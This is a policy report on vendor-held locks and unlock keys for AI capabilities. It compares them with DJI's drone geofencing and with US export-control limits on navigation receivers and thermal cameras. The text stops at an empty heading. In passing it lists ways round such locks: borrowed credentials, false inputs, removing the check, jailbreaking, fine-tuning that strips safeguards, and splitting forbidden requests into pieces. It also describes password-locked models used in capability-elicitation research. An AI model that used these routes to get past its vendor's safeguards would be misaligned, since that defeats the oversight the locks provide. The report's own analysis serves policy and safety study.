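# Vendor-Held Unlock Keys for Restricting AI Capabilities

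## What an unlock key is and where a lock can sit

A vendor-held unlock key lets the maker or host of a product control who may use some of its abilities. The vendor supplies the whole product, locks part of it, and unlocks that part for users it has approved. Software companies have long sold one version of a program and switched on the expensive features with a licence code. The Chinese drone maker DJI for years shipped drones that would not fly in certain areas without an unlock from the company. In 2026 large AI companies applied the arrangement to hazardous capabilities. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak programme both let vetted customers do security work that the companies' safeguards would otherwise interrupt.

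Such a lock is attractive because the danger of many requests to an AI system depends on who is asking. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might somebody trying to make a virus harder for the body to detect. A model that sees only the wording can't tell them apart, so it must either refuse the researcher or help the attacker. Wybitul therefore proposes verifying users through identity documents, institutional affiliation or professional certificates.

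### Gates, keys and grants

A gate is a technical check that decides whether a capability is available for a given user or request. Security engineers usually split this into two jobs. In the *Glossary* of network-security terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a "policy engine" decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, and a "policy enforcement point" carries out the decision. The two can run on different machines. For example, a vendor's server might make the decision while a chip in the customer's device enforces it. Anyone who can alter the chip could then bypass the gate without touching the server.

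An unlock key is whatever the gate accepts as proof of permission. It can be a secret string of characters, an approved account, a secret stored in hardware, or a signed licence, which is a file with a cryptographic signature that only the vendor can produce. "Vendor-held" means that the vendor issues, changes and revokes the key, even if someone else carries it. A hotel similarly decides which door a guest's key card opens and until when.

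An unlock key depends on a grant, which is the vendor's permission for a named user or organisation to use the capability, usually within limits. AI companies' own rules show that the key and the grant are separate. Until 15 December 2026, Anthropic accepts API keys (strings that identify a customer's program to the server) in its lowest security tier only if they expire within seven days, so one grant can outlast dozens of keys. At OpenAI, a grant does not reduce any refusals until the customer also enables Daybreak for the request.

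Revocation means the vendor ends all or part of a grant before it expires. Anthropic, for example, reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a customer's access if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Override authority is the power to open or close a gate against the wishes of the vendor or the user. A vendor has this power over its users if it can revoke their access. A government has it over the vendor if it can compel the vendor to grant or deny someone access. Consultation is a weaker power. For example, Anthropic reviews every application for its highest tier together with the US government, but that arrangement doesn't settle who decides if they disagree.

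### What is not a capability lock

Several other things look much the same to a user who asks for something and doesn't get it.

Some refusals apply to every customer. Anthropic prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and election interference in every tier of its programme, so no approval unlocks them. The same software may well block both these requests and an unapproved customer's legitimate security work, but the vendor will issue a key only for the security work.

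A capability lock blocks only certain capabilities, whereas a kill switch disables the whole product. For example, an OpenAI customer without Daybreak approval can still use the company's general models to review code for security flaws.

Vendors also withdraw support for products, which affects customers who have done nothing wrong. For example, approved users of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialised security model, will lose access when OpenAI retires it from its API on 1 February 2027. OpenAI tells them to move to the most capable security model still available to them.

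Finally, a developer can keep a capability out of the model by leaving texts about a dangerous subject out of the training data, and then there is nothing for a key to unlock. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, find that leaving out whole scientific fields seems to give lasting protection, but leaving out niche topics does not. "Unlearning" tries to remove knowledge after training, but Wybitul points out that many unlearning methods mask the knowledge and leave it in place. If a developer uses one of those methods, someone else may find a way to recover the knowledge, even though the developer never made a key for it.

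### Weights, hosting and classifiers

Where a lock can sit in an AI product depends on the product's components. A language model is built around its weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how it responds to a given text. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using examples. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on additional data, which changes the weights again. Developers use fine-tuning to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone else who has the weights can use it to undo that teaching.

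A hosted model runs on the computers of the vendor or its cloud partner, and users send it text and get text back over a network. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of arrangements between fully closed and fully open. One is especially relevant to locks: some vendors let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an interface, which changes a copy of the weights without giving the customer access to them. Casper and colleagues note that several research teams have used such interfaces to bring out harmful behaviour, so hosting offers less protection when the vendor also offers fine-tuning.

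A developer cannot take back model weights after publishing them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe that many existing safety protocols assume the developer can gate access, monitor use or roll back a release, and that a developer who publishes the weights gives up all three abilities. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update to its hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively, and it restored the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

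Most hosted products also include safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen the user's requests and the main model's answers and can block either. A vendor can lift this screening without removing the main model's trained refusals, or the reverse. According to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*, customers in the lower Daybreak tier get a general model without the usual system-level screening, though the model may still refuse requests with a strong potential for misuse.

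### Four places for a lock

Malware analysis, which means taking apart harmful software to find out what it does, is a useful example for comparing the places a lock can sit. Defenders do it every day, but what they learn would also help someone improve the malware, which is presumably why both companies restrict it. In October 2026 Anthropic warned ordinary users that its classifiers might interrupt this work and directed professionals to apply for access.

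Anthropic's lock sits on the vendor's server. In outline, an analyst submits a suspicious file, a classifier flags the request as restricted security work, and the system lets the request through if the analyst's account has the right grant. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes an experimental version in which the server changes the model itself to match the client's account. The server looks up which features the client has paid for. For each feature the client lacks, it attaches a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that makes the model refuse that feature. The paper tests this on skills such as mathematics and summarising text, but the same design could cover malware. Because the vendor controls the machine that runs the check, a user can do little except send it text. The vendor can also revoke a grant between requests.

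A lock can instead sit in a device, either in the firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) or in secure hardware, a component designed so that the owner cannot easily read or alter it. Suppose a security company sells a hospital a box with a model inside and no internet connection, and the box examines malware only after someone loads a signed licence. The hospital then has the machine that runs the check. MITRE's *CWE-602*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, explains that an attacker can get around a check on the customer's side by changing the values after the check has passed or by removing the check. It cites a 2022 study that found 56 vulnerabilities in industrial control products from ten vendors, several of which had left authentication to the customer's side. MITRE recommends repeating every check on the server. The hospital's box has no server to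 connect to, so the vendor has to rely on the hardware to resist tampering for as long as the owner keeps trying in private.

The lock can also sit in the model's input. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. They did this to measure how well an auditor could bring out hidden abilities, not to propose a product. An analyst using such a model would include the password with the suspicious code to get a competent analysis. Without the password, the model would answer as a weaker model would, perhaps with no sign that anything was locked.

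A password lock is only the model's trained response to a string, so who can remove it depends on where the model runs. If the vendor hosts the model, an outsider can guess or borrow the password, or try other wordings. An outsider who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, and He et al. note that earlier researchers had reactivated locked features this way.

El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, respond to that weakness by moving the lock into the weights. Their key is a set of instructions for rearranging about 5 per cent of the model's weights. The downloaded file runs as an ordinary public model unless the user first applies the key, which turns it into a second model with further skills. The models they tested were tiny by current standards, with at most 650 million weights, and the locked skills were harmless stand-ins such as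 Spanish and facts about invented people. In a malware version, the hospital and the attacker would download the same file, but only the hospital would have the key.

Here the user controls the machine completely, and there is no separate check to delete. The lock's security depends on keeping the key secret and on how well the locked skill resists fine-tuning. El Feghali and colleagues report that it did resist fine-tuning in their tests. But the vendor can't revoke access. A customer who has applied the key once can keep the unlocked model indefinitely, and can pass the key on to anyone else with the same download. The vendor can only change the key for the next release.

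### Five ways round a lock

Known ways round these locks fall into five kinds.

1. A borrowed or fraudulent credential. The gate works as designed and the wrong person goes through it. OpenAI forbids approved customers to share or sell their access for this reason.
2. A false input. The gate relies on some fact about the user or device, such as its location, and someone supplies a wrong one.
3. Removal of the check. Someone deletes or alters the gate. Casper and colleagues describe filters outside an open-weight model as trivial to disable, and enough fine-tuning can undo safeguards inside it.
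4. Persuading the model past the lock. Practitioners call this jailbreaking: writing prompts that get a model to produce what its safeguards should withhold.
5. Use of an unlocked substitute. The user leaves the gate alone and gets the capability from another product. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent tests, so a lock on a general skill may not stay useful for long.

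Of these, only removal requires control of the machine, or a fine-tuning interface that gives nearly as much control. A vendor that keeps its model on its own servers has dealt with removal but still faces the other four. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, which mostly limits removal on those models to well-resourced groups.

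The kinds overlap. A user who falsely claims in a chat to be a hospital's malware analyst is supplying a false input if a gate reads the claim as data, and is persuading the model if the model itself evaluates the claim. Wybitul's complaint that users write the context and can make it up applies to both cases. Breaking one forbidden question into several innocent ones is even harder to classify. It is closest to persuasion because it works through wording, but the gate never receives the request it would have blocked. Wybitul proposes refusing the borderline pieces by default and answering them only for verified users. An attacker would then need a credential, so attackers would shift from persuasion to fraud.

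### Two hard cases

The hospital's offline box might have a licence for malware analysis that runs until 30 June. On 1 July the box compares the licence with its own clock and stops analysing. This check is a gate, and the signed licence is an unlock key. The licence expired on a date both sides knew, without any action by the vendor, so this isn't revocation. The vendor can't revoke the licence early because no message reaches the box. It can only refuse to issue the next one, so if it changes its mind, it may have to wait up to a full licence term for the change to take effect. Anthropic's seven-day keys also expire, but the server checks them, so the company doesn't have to wait for the week to end. An offline box is also open to a false input, since its owner may be able to set the clock.

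The other case is a product that works only while its vendor keeps updating it. A malware scanner may depend on weekly descriptions of new threats. If the vendor stops sending them, the scanner still catches old malware but misses more and more new malware. No check blocks the scanner from running, so there is no gate and no unlock key, however much leverage the vendor has. Buyers of the American F-35 fighter have argued over whether this kind of dependence amounts to a kill switch. If the scanner were instead designed not to start when its last update was more than thirty days old, each update would also serve as a licence, and the scanner would be in the same position as the hospital's box.

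One way to tell the two apart is to ask what the product would do if the vendor disappeared. A product that would stop on a set date has a gate, while one that would slowly get worse does not. A hosted model would stop working immediately, for every user and every skill. A company that can lock malware analysis on its own servers therefore always has a kill switch too, even if it never meant to build one.

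## Case history: drone geofencing

Geofencing restricts what a device does according to its measured location. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, built a geofence into its products in 2013 to keep them away from airports, and later extended it to prisons, power plants and central Washington. DJI controlled the lock, even though customers owned the drones and kept them at home. Customers with a good reason to fly in many of the restricted places could unlock it. No law required the scheme, and DJI stopped enforcing it in the United States in January 2025.

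### The White House crash

On 26 January 2015 a DJI Phantom crashed in the grounds of the White House. Its pilot worked for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and had flown it there by accident, according to Techdirt's *You Don't Own What You Bought*. Two days later Kedmey (2015) reported that DJI would disable all its drones within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington. A company spokesman said DJI had already planned the update and was bringing it forward (*Drone maker plans software to block Washington flights*, 2015). DJI soon withdrew the update after reports of "unanticipated flight behavior", according to The Verge's *Unexpected issues force drone maker DJI to roll back 'White House' update*. The rushed release may have contributed to the problem.

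Techdirt objected in a headline that people had bought a drone and its maker was now changing what it could do. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2015) made a more practical objection in *Programming No-Fly Zones into Drones*. He compared the geofence to digital rights management, the software meant to stop buyers from copying films and music, and predicted that it would fail in the same ways. The comparison fits owners who want to get past the fence much better than owners who have never heard of the restriction, and much of the later argument depends on how many owners there are of each kind.

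### How the fence and its keys worked

Schulman (2017), then DJI's vice president for policy, explained the mechanism to a US Senate committee in *Prepared Statement*. The drone uses GPS to compare its position with a stored map of sensitive places. When it comes near one, the pilot gets a warning. If the pilot keeps going, the drone overrides the controls and hovers outside the boundary. If someone carries the drone inside the boundary, it will not take off.

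DJI's November 2015 announcement replaced the original "No Fly Zone" system with one called GEO, which let users unlock some places themselves. It had three kinds of zone:

- In a warning zone, such as a protected wildlife area, the pilot saw a message and could carry on.
- In an authorization zone, such as the area around an airport, the drone would not fly until the user unlocked the zone through a verified account.
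- In a restricted zone, such as Washington, the drone would not fly and the user could not unlock it.

The zones around a large airport later became elaborate. DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* describes a restricted rectangle 1.2 km wide that ran the length of the runway and 3 km beyond each end. An oval authorization zone surrounded the rectangle, and beyond that was a 2 km belt where the pilot only had to confirm a warning. DJI also capped the drone's height under the flight paths, at 60 metres close to the runway and 150 metres further out.

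Users verified their accounts with a credit card, debit card or mobile phone number. DJI did not check whether a user had permission to fly near the airport, and said in its announcement that this was the user's own responsibility. The key therefore proved only that DJI's verification partner could trace the user. If investigators later compelled disclosure, the partner could supply the card or phone details behind an unlock at a given place and time. Schulman called this "accountable self-authorization".

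Users could later unlock restricted zones too, but only with DJI's approval, and the drone enforced DJI's decision. The user applied online, an employee reviewed the application, and DJI issued an unlocking licence. DJI's *Unlock Flyzone Sample*, a guide for app developers, describes how, for some models, the app fetched the licence from DJI's server and passed it to the aircraft.

Schulman told the senators that the main lesson DJI had learned from its customers was that a drone's location is a poor guide to whether its pilot has permission to fly there. The airports department of Ventura County, California, used a drone to inspect its own airfields and watch for wildlife, but DJI's geofence blocked this work at first. Wybitul makes much the same complaint about AI models that judge a request by its wording.

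### What a fire or police department had to submit

Emergency services needed to fly in restricted places often and at short notice, so DJI gave them long-term keys through its Qualified Entities Program. DJI's 2021 contract with the police department of Everett, Washington, promised to remove all geofencing within the United States, and altitude limits on enterprise aircraft as well. The department had to submit:

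- an application form and a signed copy of the terms
- the chief pilot's licence from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, or an equivalent authorization, with a fresh copy every six months
- a spreadsheet of its users and aircraft
- a letter of authorization on official letterhead
- contact details for the manager of its drone programme, also updated every six months.

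Private companies also had to send tax paperwork and detailed operating procedures. *QEP* (Singh 2021), a guide on DJI's website, says that approval normally took one to three days in North America and up to ten working days in Europe. The department then loaded a certificate, valid for at least five years, onto each drone. DJI tied the certificate to the serial number of the drone's flight controller and to the user's account, so a repaired drone might need new paperwork, and departments had to report lost or stolen drones. The terms barred departments from lending their unlocked access or reselling a drone without restoring the no-fly zones. DJI could end a department's rights immediately for a breach.

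Some agencies asked for broad unlocks. The state of Colorado published a template letter, in *Public Safety DJI Geo-fencing Unlock Assistance*, that agencies can use to ask DJI to unlock every DJI drone they own or operate, across the whole state.

This way of granting unlocks was fairly careful by the standards of consumer technology, but it still failed people. In Hollister's February 2025 interview, *DJI explains why it won't stop drones from flying*, DJI's director of public safety integration, Wayne Baker, said that crews ran into trouble when they went to help in another area or changed logins. He gave the example of a search for a missing autistic child in bad weather. Neither Baker nor Adam Welsh, DJI's head of global policy, could point to a death or injury that an unlocking delay had caused, though Baker thought it reasonable to infer that delays had reduced some victims' chances.

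### Why DJI removed the fence

DJI made the change in Europe first. According to its January 2025 announcement, the change reached the UK, Belgium, Germany and France in January 2024, and Estonia, Finland and Luxembourg that June. The remaining EU countries were due to follow in January 2025, and US customers could install the update from 13 January. Former no-fly zones became "enhanced warning zones", where the pilot could dismiss the warning. Zones elsewhere could still block a flight entirely, as DroneXL (2025) warned American pilots planning to travel.

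One of the reasons DJI gave was that its approval process duplicated the FAA's. The FAA's automated service, LAANC, can immediately approve a flight near an airport, but a pilot with that approval still had to apply to DJI and wait for a person to review the request. Welsh estimated that about half of US urban areas lie in controlled airspace, so a roofing surveyor could lose a job while waiting for the second permission. DJI had also based its airport zones on an international standard that didn't always match the FAA's maps, and it now replaced them with official FAA data.

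DJI also argued that the operator should be responsible for a flight. Welsh pointed out that a Cessna doesn't stop its pilot from flying anywhere. The FAA now had Remote ID, a rule that makes drones broadcast an identifying signal, much like a car's number plate, so that the authorities can find whoever is flying. Remote ID may help the police identify a pilot after a drone has flown over an airport, but it doesn't keep the drone out. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) noted that it also doesn't apply to many drones under 250 grams, which the old geofence did cover.

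In a follow-up article DJI maintained that the fence had always been "an educational - not an enforcement - tool". That claim is hard to reconcile with a drone that overrode its pilot and hovered at a boundary. The company also denied any political motive, while Congress was threatening to ban its products. Its account of the workload is easier to believe. Welsh said that the work of reviewing applications had been growing exponentially and that DJI had added staff to cover it around the clock, though he denied that the aim was to save money. DJI paid for the reviewers and received the complaints, while the fence mostly protected airline passengers and pilots who had never bought a drone.

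The best-known critic was Schulman, who had led development of the 2015 system and had since left the company. He wrote in posts quoted in Popular Science's *New DJI drone policy could fuel even more conspiracy theories* that the removal could have an enormous effect, especially among pilots who know little about airspace restrictions, and that there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed to aviation safety. The posts give no figures. In 2017 he had told the Senate that he was certain geofencing had done a lot of good, but that the benefit "will always be unknowable". The public evidence seems to fit this earlier statement better.

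### The collision over Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, four days before the US change, Peter Tripp Akemann launched a drone from the top of a car park in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades fire. The FAA had banned drones from the area. He flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it, according to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025). It hit a Super Scooper, a water-dropping plane from Quebec with two crew members aboard, and tore a hole of about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing. The plane landed safely but went out of service for repairs. ABC7's *Culver City man who crashed drone into Super Scooper gets 2 weeks* (2025) reported that Akemann later received 14 days in prison, 30 days of home detention and about $156,000 in restitution and fines.

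The drone that hit the firefighting airplane was a DJI Mini 3 Pro, according to PetaPixel's *Man Who Crashed Drone into Firefighting Airplane Gets Jailtime* (2025). The US geofence was still in force that day, so the crash is better evidence about the geofence's limits than about the danger of a drone without one. Hunterbrook's *China's DJI, World's Largest Drone Manufacturer, No Longer Blocks Flights Over Airports* used the crash to illustrate that danger.

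A permanent map can't include temporary flight restrictions, such as those around a wildfire, so DJI had to send each one to the drones. A drone received it only if its owner connected to the internet before flying. DJI knew about this gap from the start, and in 2015 it told customers who flew offline that it was still working on an approach for them. A vendor that checks requests on its own server, as AI companies do with hosted models, can update the rules for everybody at once.

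A current map might not have stopped Akemann either. Welsh told Hollister that DJI had covered the fires with a zone that pilots could unlock themselves, so that firefighters could still fly their drones. He argued that a hard lock could have hampered firefighters and failed to stop onlookers, who were less likely to have the update. Neither Welsh nor the prosecutors said whether Akemann's drone had received the zone or whether he had unlocked it.

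### Modified drones

Welsh also said that the fence "was never going to stop a bad actor", because an owner could keep the drone from detecting its location, which the previous section calls a false input. Other users removed the check itself, using modified software that sellers have offered since at least 2017. DJI released updates that fixed the flaws the early modifications relied on. Drones running modified software have flown in the war in Ukraine, where both sides use DJI models for reconnaissance and to drop grenades. DJI suspended sales in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022, but drones kept reaching the front through other sellers.

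Civilians have also shown interest in such software. US Air Force investigators found that a man who had flown a drone over Vandenberg Space Force Base in California had exchanged messages about software hacks to get around altitude limits, according to AFOSI's *Chinese national sentenced following drone flight during restricted launch*. He received four months in jail.

DJI designed its geofence mainly for people who break airspace rules without knowing it. Newsday reported that in July 2025 a sheriff's deputy found a child flying a small drone near an airport on Long Island. The child's father said he had not known about the restrictions, and the deputy showed him an app for checking airspace boundaries.

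### Incursions before and after

If the geofence had been stopping many such people, airspace incursions should have risen after January 2025. The longest official series is the FAA's *Drone Sightings Near Airports*, which collects reports from pilots, citizens and police. Reports peak in warm weather, so a fair comparison uses the same quarter in different years.

Reported sightings did rise at first. Drone Industry Review (2025) gives 327 reports for January to March 2024 and 411 for the same months of 2025. For July to September, Scientific American put the 2024 figure at more than 400, and Magill (2026), in *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*, gives 532 for 2025. The rise then stopped. Magill reports 320 sightings for January to March 2026, slightly fewer than in the same quarter of 2024, when the geofence was still in place. The April to June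 figure was 617 in 2025 and 601 in 2026.

So the removal doesn't seem to have caused a large and lasting increase in reported sightings. A smaller effect could easily go undetected in these numbers. The first quarter of 2025 came right after a national panic about mysterious drones over New Jersey, which probably made people quicker to report lights in the sky. The number of drones was also growing. DJI's change took effect only when an owner accepted the update, so some drones presumably kept the old geofence for months.

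A sighting isn't a confirmed drone, either, and a pilot who glimpses something at 3,000 feet can hardly tell who made it. In June 2026 the crew of a United Airlines flight reported a possible drone on the approach to Newark, and the FAA found no evidence of one. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, called the accuracy and completeness of the FAA's drone safety data "questionable", according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Report Questions Drone Safety Data* (2018).

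Figures from wildfires look much worse. The US Forest Service documented 218 drone sightings over active fires in 2025, compared with 125 in the previous seven years combined, according to *Record Drone Sightings Forced Wildfire Airspace Shutdowns Last Year* (2026). DJI's removal of its geofence may not be to blame, because the fence had always been weakest over fires, for the reasons the Los Angeles crash exposed. Encounters also increased over farmland, where DJI had few permanent zones to remove. In 2025, 20 per cent of crop-spraying operators reported an unsafe encounter, according to AVweb's *Ag Aircraft Drone Encounters Increased In 2025 Season*. More drones in the air would explain both trends at least as well as the removal of the geofence.

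Better data would still describe only one company's voluntary scheme. DJI chose the zones, made most of them easy to unlock and changed the rules at will, and there was no comparison group. Its record is good evidence of how much reviewing a lock requires and how often it stops people who already have permission. But it can't show whether a legally required geofence, with the regulator's own data and instant approvals, would have prevented more incursions.

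### What regulators did

No US regulator has tried that. After the 2015 incidents, Senator Chuck Schumer proposed requiring geofencing in every drone sold in America, but the bill stalled (Leswing 2015, *Why Your Drone Can't Fly Near Airports Anymore*). DJI opposed a mandate at the time. When the company removed its fence ten years later, the FAA told Hunterbrook that it "does not require geofencing from drone manufacturers" and that operators must comply with FAA rules. Welsh said that regulators had never really expressed an opinion on the fence and that DJI, having installed it voluntarily, was free to remove it.

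The FAA has since focused on punishing pilots. In *FAA Steps Up Drone Enforcement in 2025*, the agency lists fines and says it suspended or revoked the licences of eight drone pilots that year, one for flying in restricted airspace near Mar-a-Lago. That is few compared with the 1,864 reported drone sightings near airports in 2025, even if many of those were not drones.

The strongest action against DJI was over national security, not where its drones fly. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission put new foreign-made drones on a list that bars them from sale in the US. Digital Camera World's *Is DJI banned in the US?* explains that Americans can still buy and fly the existing models. In the US, those models now only warn a pilot who is heading for an airport.

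## Case history: locks and limits on exported weapons and sensors

DJI built its geofence voluntarily, but American makers of weapons, navigation receivers and thermal cameras must follow export law, which restricts who may have their products and designs. Some comply by limiting what a product can do, and others by controlling who can open a file. The evidence for these locks varies. Published regulations set out the limits on receivers and cameras, but unnamed officials are the source for the story of altered rocket launchers in Ukraine, and the F-35 fighter's "kill switch" is a rumour.

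### Two export regimes

The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military items listed in the US Munitions List. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover most other goods, including "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the EAR and publishes the Commerce Control List.

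According to *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment* (Kim, 2022), an exporter first checks whether a product is on the Munitions List, in which case it needs an ITAR licence. If it is on the Commerce Control List instead, it may need an EAR licence, though an exception lets some products go to 37 allied countries without one. Exporters label most other products "EAR99". These are generally low-technology consumer goods and can usually be exported without a licence unless the country, the buyer or the intended use is prohibited.

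Both regimes also control information. Emailing a missile drawing to a factory in France is an export, and so is showing it to a French engineer in Texas. Lawyers call the second case a "deemed export". BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that the law treats the disclosure as an export to the person's own country. For example, according to New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, passing infrared camera technology to a Chinese national in the United States may count as sending it to China. US citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people, such as refugees, are exempt. The EAR also exempts fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish.

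The two regimes define a person's country differently. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, the EAR uses the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, while ITAR counts every citizenship the person has ever held, as well as any current permanent residency. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* discusses an Indian citizen with permanent residency in the UK. A disclosure to this person is an export to the UK under the EAR, but under ITAR it would be an export to both the UK and India. A company therefore can't comply with ITAR by checking only a person's current passport. The June 2026 order against two of Anthropic's models also used nationality as its test.

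### Who can open the file

A defence contractor may keep its drawings on a server that staff and suppliers reach over the internet. One simple precaution is geoblocking, which refuses service based on a user's apparent country or nationality. The server estimates the country from the user's internet address and rejects foreign connections.

Geoblocking by IP address is a poor way to enforce rules about people. It admits the French engineer in Texas and anyone abroad who routes a connection through an American address. It also shuts out an American employee on a business trip to Germany. In *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019), the notice that introduced its rules on encrypted data, the State Department says that ITAR lets most Americans abroad reach controlled data over their employer's private network. DJI had the same problem when it used a drone's location to guess whether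 the pilot had permission. To comply, a contractor also has to check the person, for example by linking each account to a record of citizenship and residence.

The 2019 notice gave companies another option. Under section 120.54 of ITAR, sending or storing technical data abroad is not an export if the company encrypts it properly. The current text is in eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*, part of the government's online edition of its regulations. It sets these conditions:

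- The data is unclassified.
- The encryption runs end to end, from the sender's own secure network to the recipient's.
- The encryption meets a federal standard or is at least as strong as AES-128, a widely used cipher.
- Nobody intentionally sends the data to, or stores it in, a country on ITAR's list of proscribed countries, or sends it from one.

"End to end" also means that no third party receives the means of decryption. A cloud company in Ireland can therefore store encrypted missile drawings without this counting as an export. If the company also has the decryption key, the exemption no longer applies. The customer therefore has to keep the key from the vendor, whereas in most of the arrangements in this report the vendor keeps the key to control the customer.

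Cloud services often decrypt files to scan them for viruses or check spelling. Several companies asked the Department of State to allow this, and it refused. It also refused to let customers rely on a cloud company's contractual promise about where the company would store their data.

ITAR has separate rules for "access information", its term for decryption keys, network access codes and passwords. Before giving a foreign person a key that would open controlled data, a company needs authorization to release the data to that person. Giving someone access to only the encrypted file is not an export. Companies asked for the EAR's more lenient rule, which depends on what the person handing over the key knew, but the State Department refused.

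The locked file can therefore be sent to most of the world, and the law mainly restricts the key. El Feghali and colleagues' locked AI weights also combine a public file with a restricted key. Unlike an encrypted drawing, however, a locked model is usable without its key, and someone might recover the missing skill by further training. Regulators would also need a way to measure the lock's strength. The Department of State declined to exempt tokenized data, in which random tokens replace pieces of a document, because it had no recognised standard for setting a minimum strength. Locks in AI weights have no such standard yet either.

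### Speed limits in navigation receivers

A satellite-navigation receiver that works at very high speed could help guide a missile. The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier countries, therefore covers airborne receivers that work at more than 600 metres per second (2,160 km/h). The United States applies this threshold in two export-control lists. eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* uses it to mark military receivers for stricter missile-technology controls. For civilian receivers, Kim cites entry 7A105 of the Commerce Control List, which covers equipment designed or modified for airborne use that can provide navigation information above that speed. Ordinary commercial GPS receivers normally fall under a much less restrictive entry, 7A994.

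An older rule specified an altitude as well as a speed. A copy of the former text in Deltek's *US Munitions List Category XV* covers receivers designed to produce results "above 60,000 feet altitude and at 1,000 knots velocity or greater" (about 18 km and 1,850 km/h). A receiver had to be designed for both to be covered. Weather balloons can rise well above 18 km but travel slowly, so a maker that switched its receivers off at that altitude regardless of speed would disable them for balloonists unnecessarily. The current entries for receivers give a speed but no altitude. The State Department moved military receivers to a different part of its list at the end of 2016, and the vast majority of civil receivers are outside ITAR altogether, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *ITAR Controls on GPS/GNSS Receivers Updated*.

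These rules put receivers that work above a set speed in a more heavily controlled category. They don't require a speed limiter, but they give a company a reason to write firmware that stops giving a position above that speed. The company can still sell an unrestricted version to a customer with the right licence, in which case the government decides who may have the capability and the company supplies it.

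### Frame-rate caps in thermal cameras

Firefighters, building inspectors and soldiers aiming at night all use thermal cameras, which form an image from heat. The Commerce Control List, as published on eCFR, exempts a common type of uncooled camera from its main entry if it produces no more than nine frames per second (9 Hz). The jerky picture at that rate is good enough for finding a leak in a wall, but a gunner would find it much harder to use for following a moving vehicle.

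The difference affects what companies sell. Slides from the Department of Energy list a 30 Hz Teledyne FLIR camera core that costs $6,000 and falls under the main entry. OEM Cameras offers 7.5 Hz cameras, and its *Export Conditions* says they may be eligible for export to most countries without a licence. Among the faster cameras, those that exceed 60 Hz or have more than 111,000 sensor elements face tighter regional controls. A 320 by 240 sensor has 76,800 elements, which is below the threshold, while the Teledyne core's 640 by 512 sensor has about 328,000.

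A cap on a camera's performance is useful only if it stays in place. In 2009 BIS began to require an export licence for software that increases the frame rate of certain thermal cameras, presumably because software could do this to some cameras already on sale. BIS (2023) likewise lists software that will "enhance or release" the performance of high-speed cameras so that they reach a controlled level. Under these rules, an unlock key can need its own licence even if the locked camera doesn't.

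Even a camera capped at 9 Hz may need an export licence if the exporter knows that it will go to a military user or be built into military equipment, according to Nixon Peabody's *BIS issues new controls for specific cameras* (2024). In 2024 BIS lifted the military-user rule for some of America's closest allies, but it still requires a licence for cameras that will be built into certain foreign military equipment.

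### When a lock changes a product's legal status

For the 9 Hz exemption, a maker only has to show that the camera's maximum frame rate is low enough. Other exemptions have stricter requirements for the lock. One on the Commerce Control List covers thermal cameras that help people drive passenger cars weighing less than 4,500 kg. The camera must work only in the car it was made for or in an authorized test facility, and it must contain a mechanism that "forces the camera not to function when it is removed". eCFR has a similar condition for certain light-amplifying detectors, whose sensitivity the maker must limit. Either the limiter must be part of the detector, so that removing it would ruin the detector, or the detector must not work without it.

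These are brief legal requirements for tamper resistance. They describe what should happen when someone interferes with the device, but not how skilled or well-funded an attacker the lock should withstand. BIS can ask the maker for details.

For more dangerous products, the law disregards some restrictions. The eCFR text of the Munitions List classifies a rocket by the maximum range its design allows with a full load of fuel, regardless of "operational restrictions" or limits imposed by data links. A company therefore can't move a long-range rocket into a less restrictive category by promising to control it remotely. The Commerce Control List treats some modular high-speed cameras similarly, classifying them by what they could do with the manufacturer's available plug-ins, even if the customer hasn't bought any.

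A regulator deciding how to treat a locked AI model would have to make a similar choice. It could judge the model with the lock on, require proof that the lock resists tampering, or judge the model as if the lock weren't there. The rocket rule seems most suitable for an open-weight model with a very dangerous skill, because an owner can try to defeat the lock in private for years.

### HIMARS launchers

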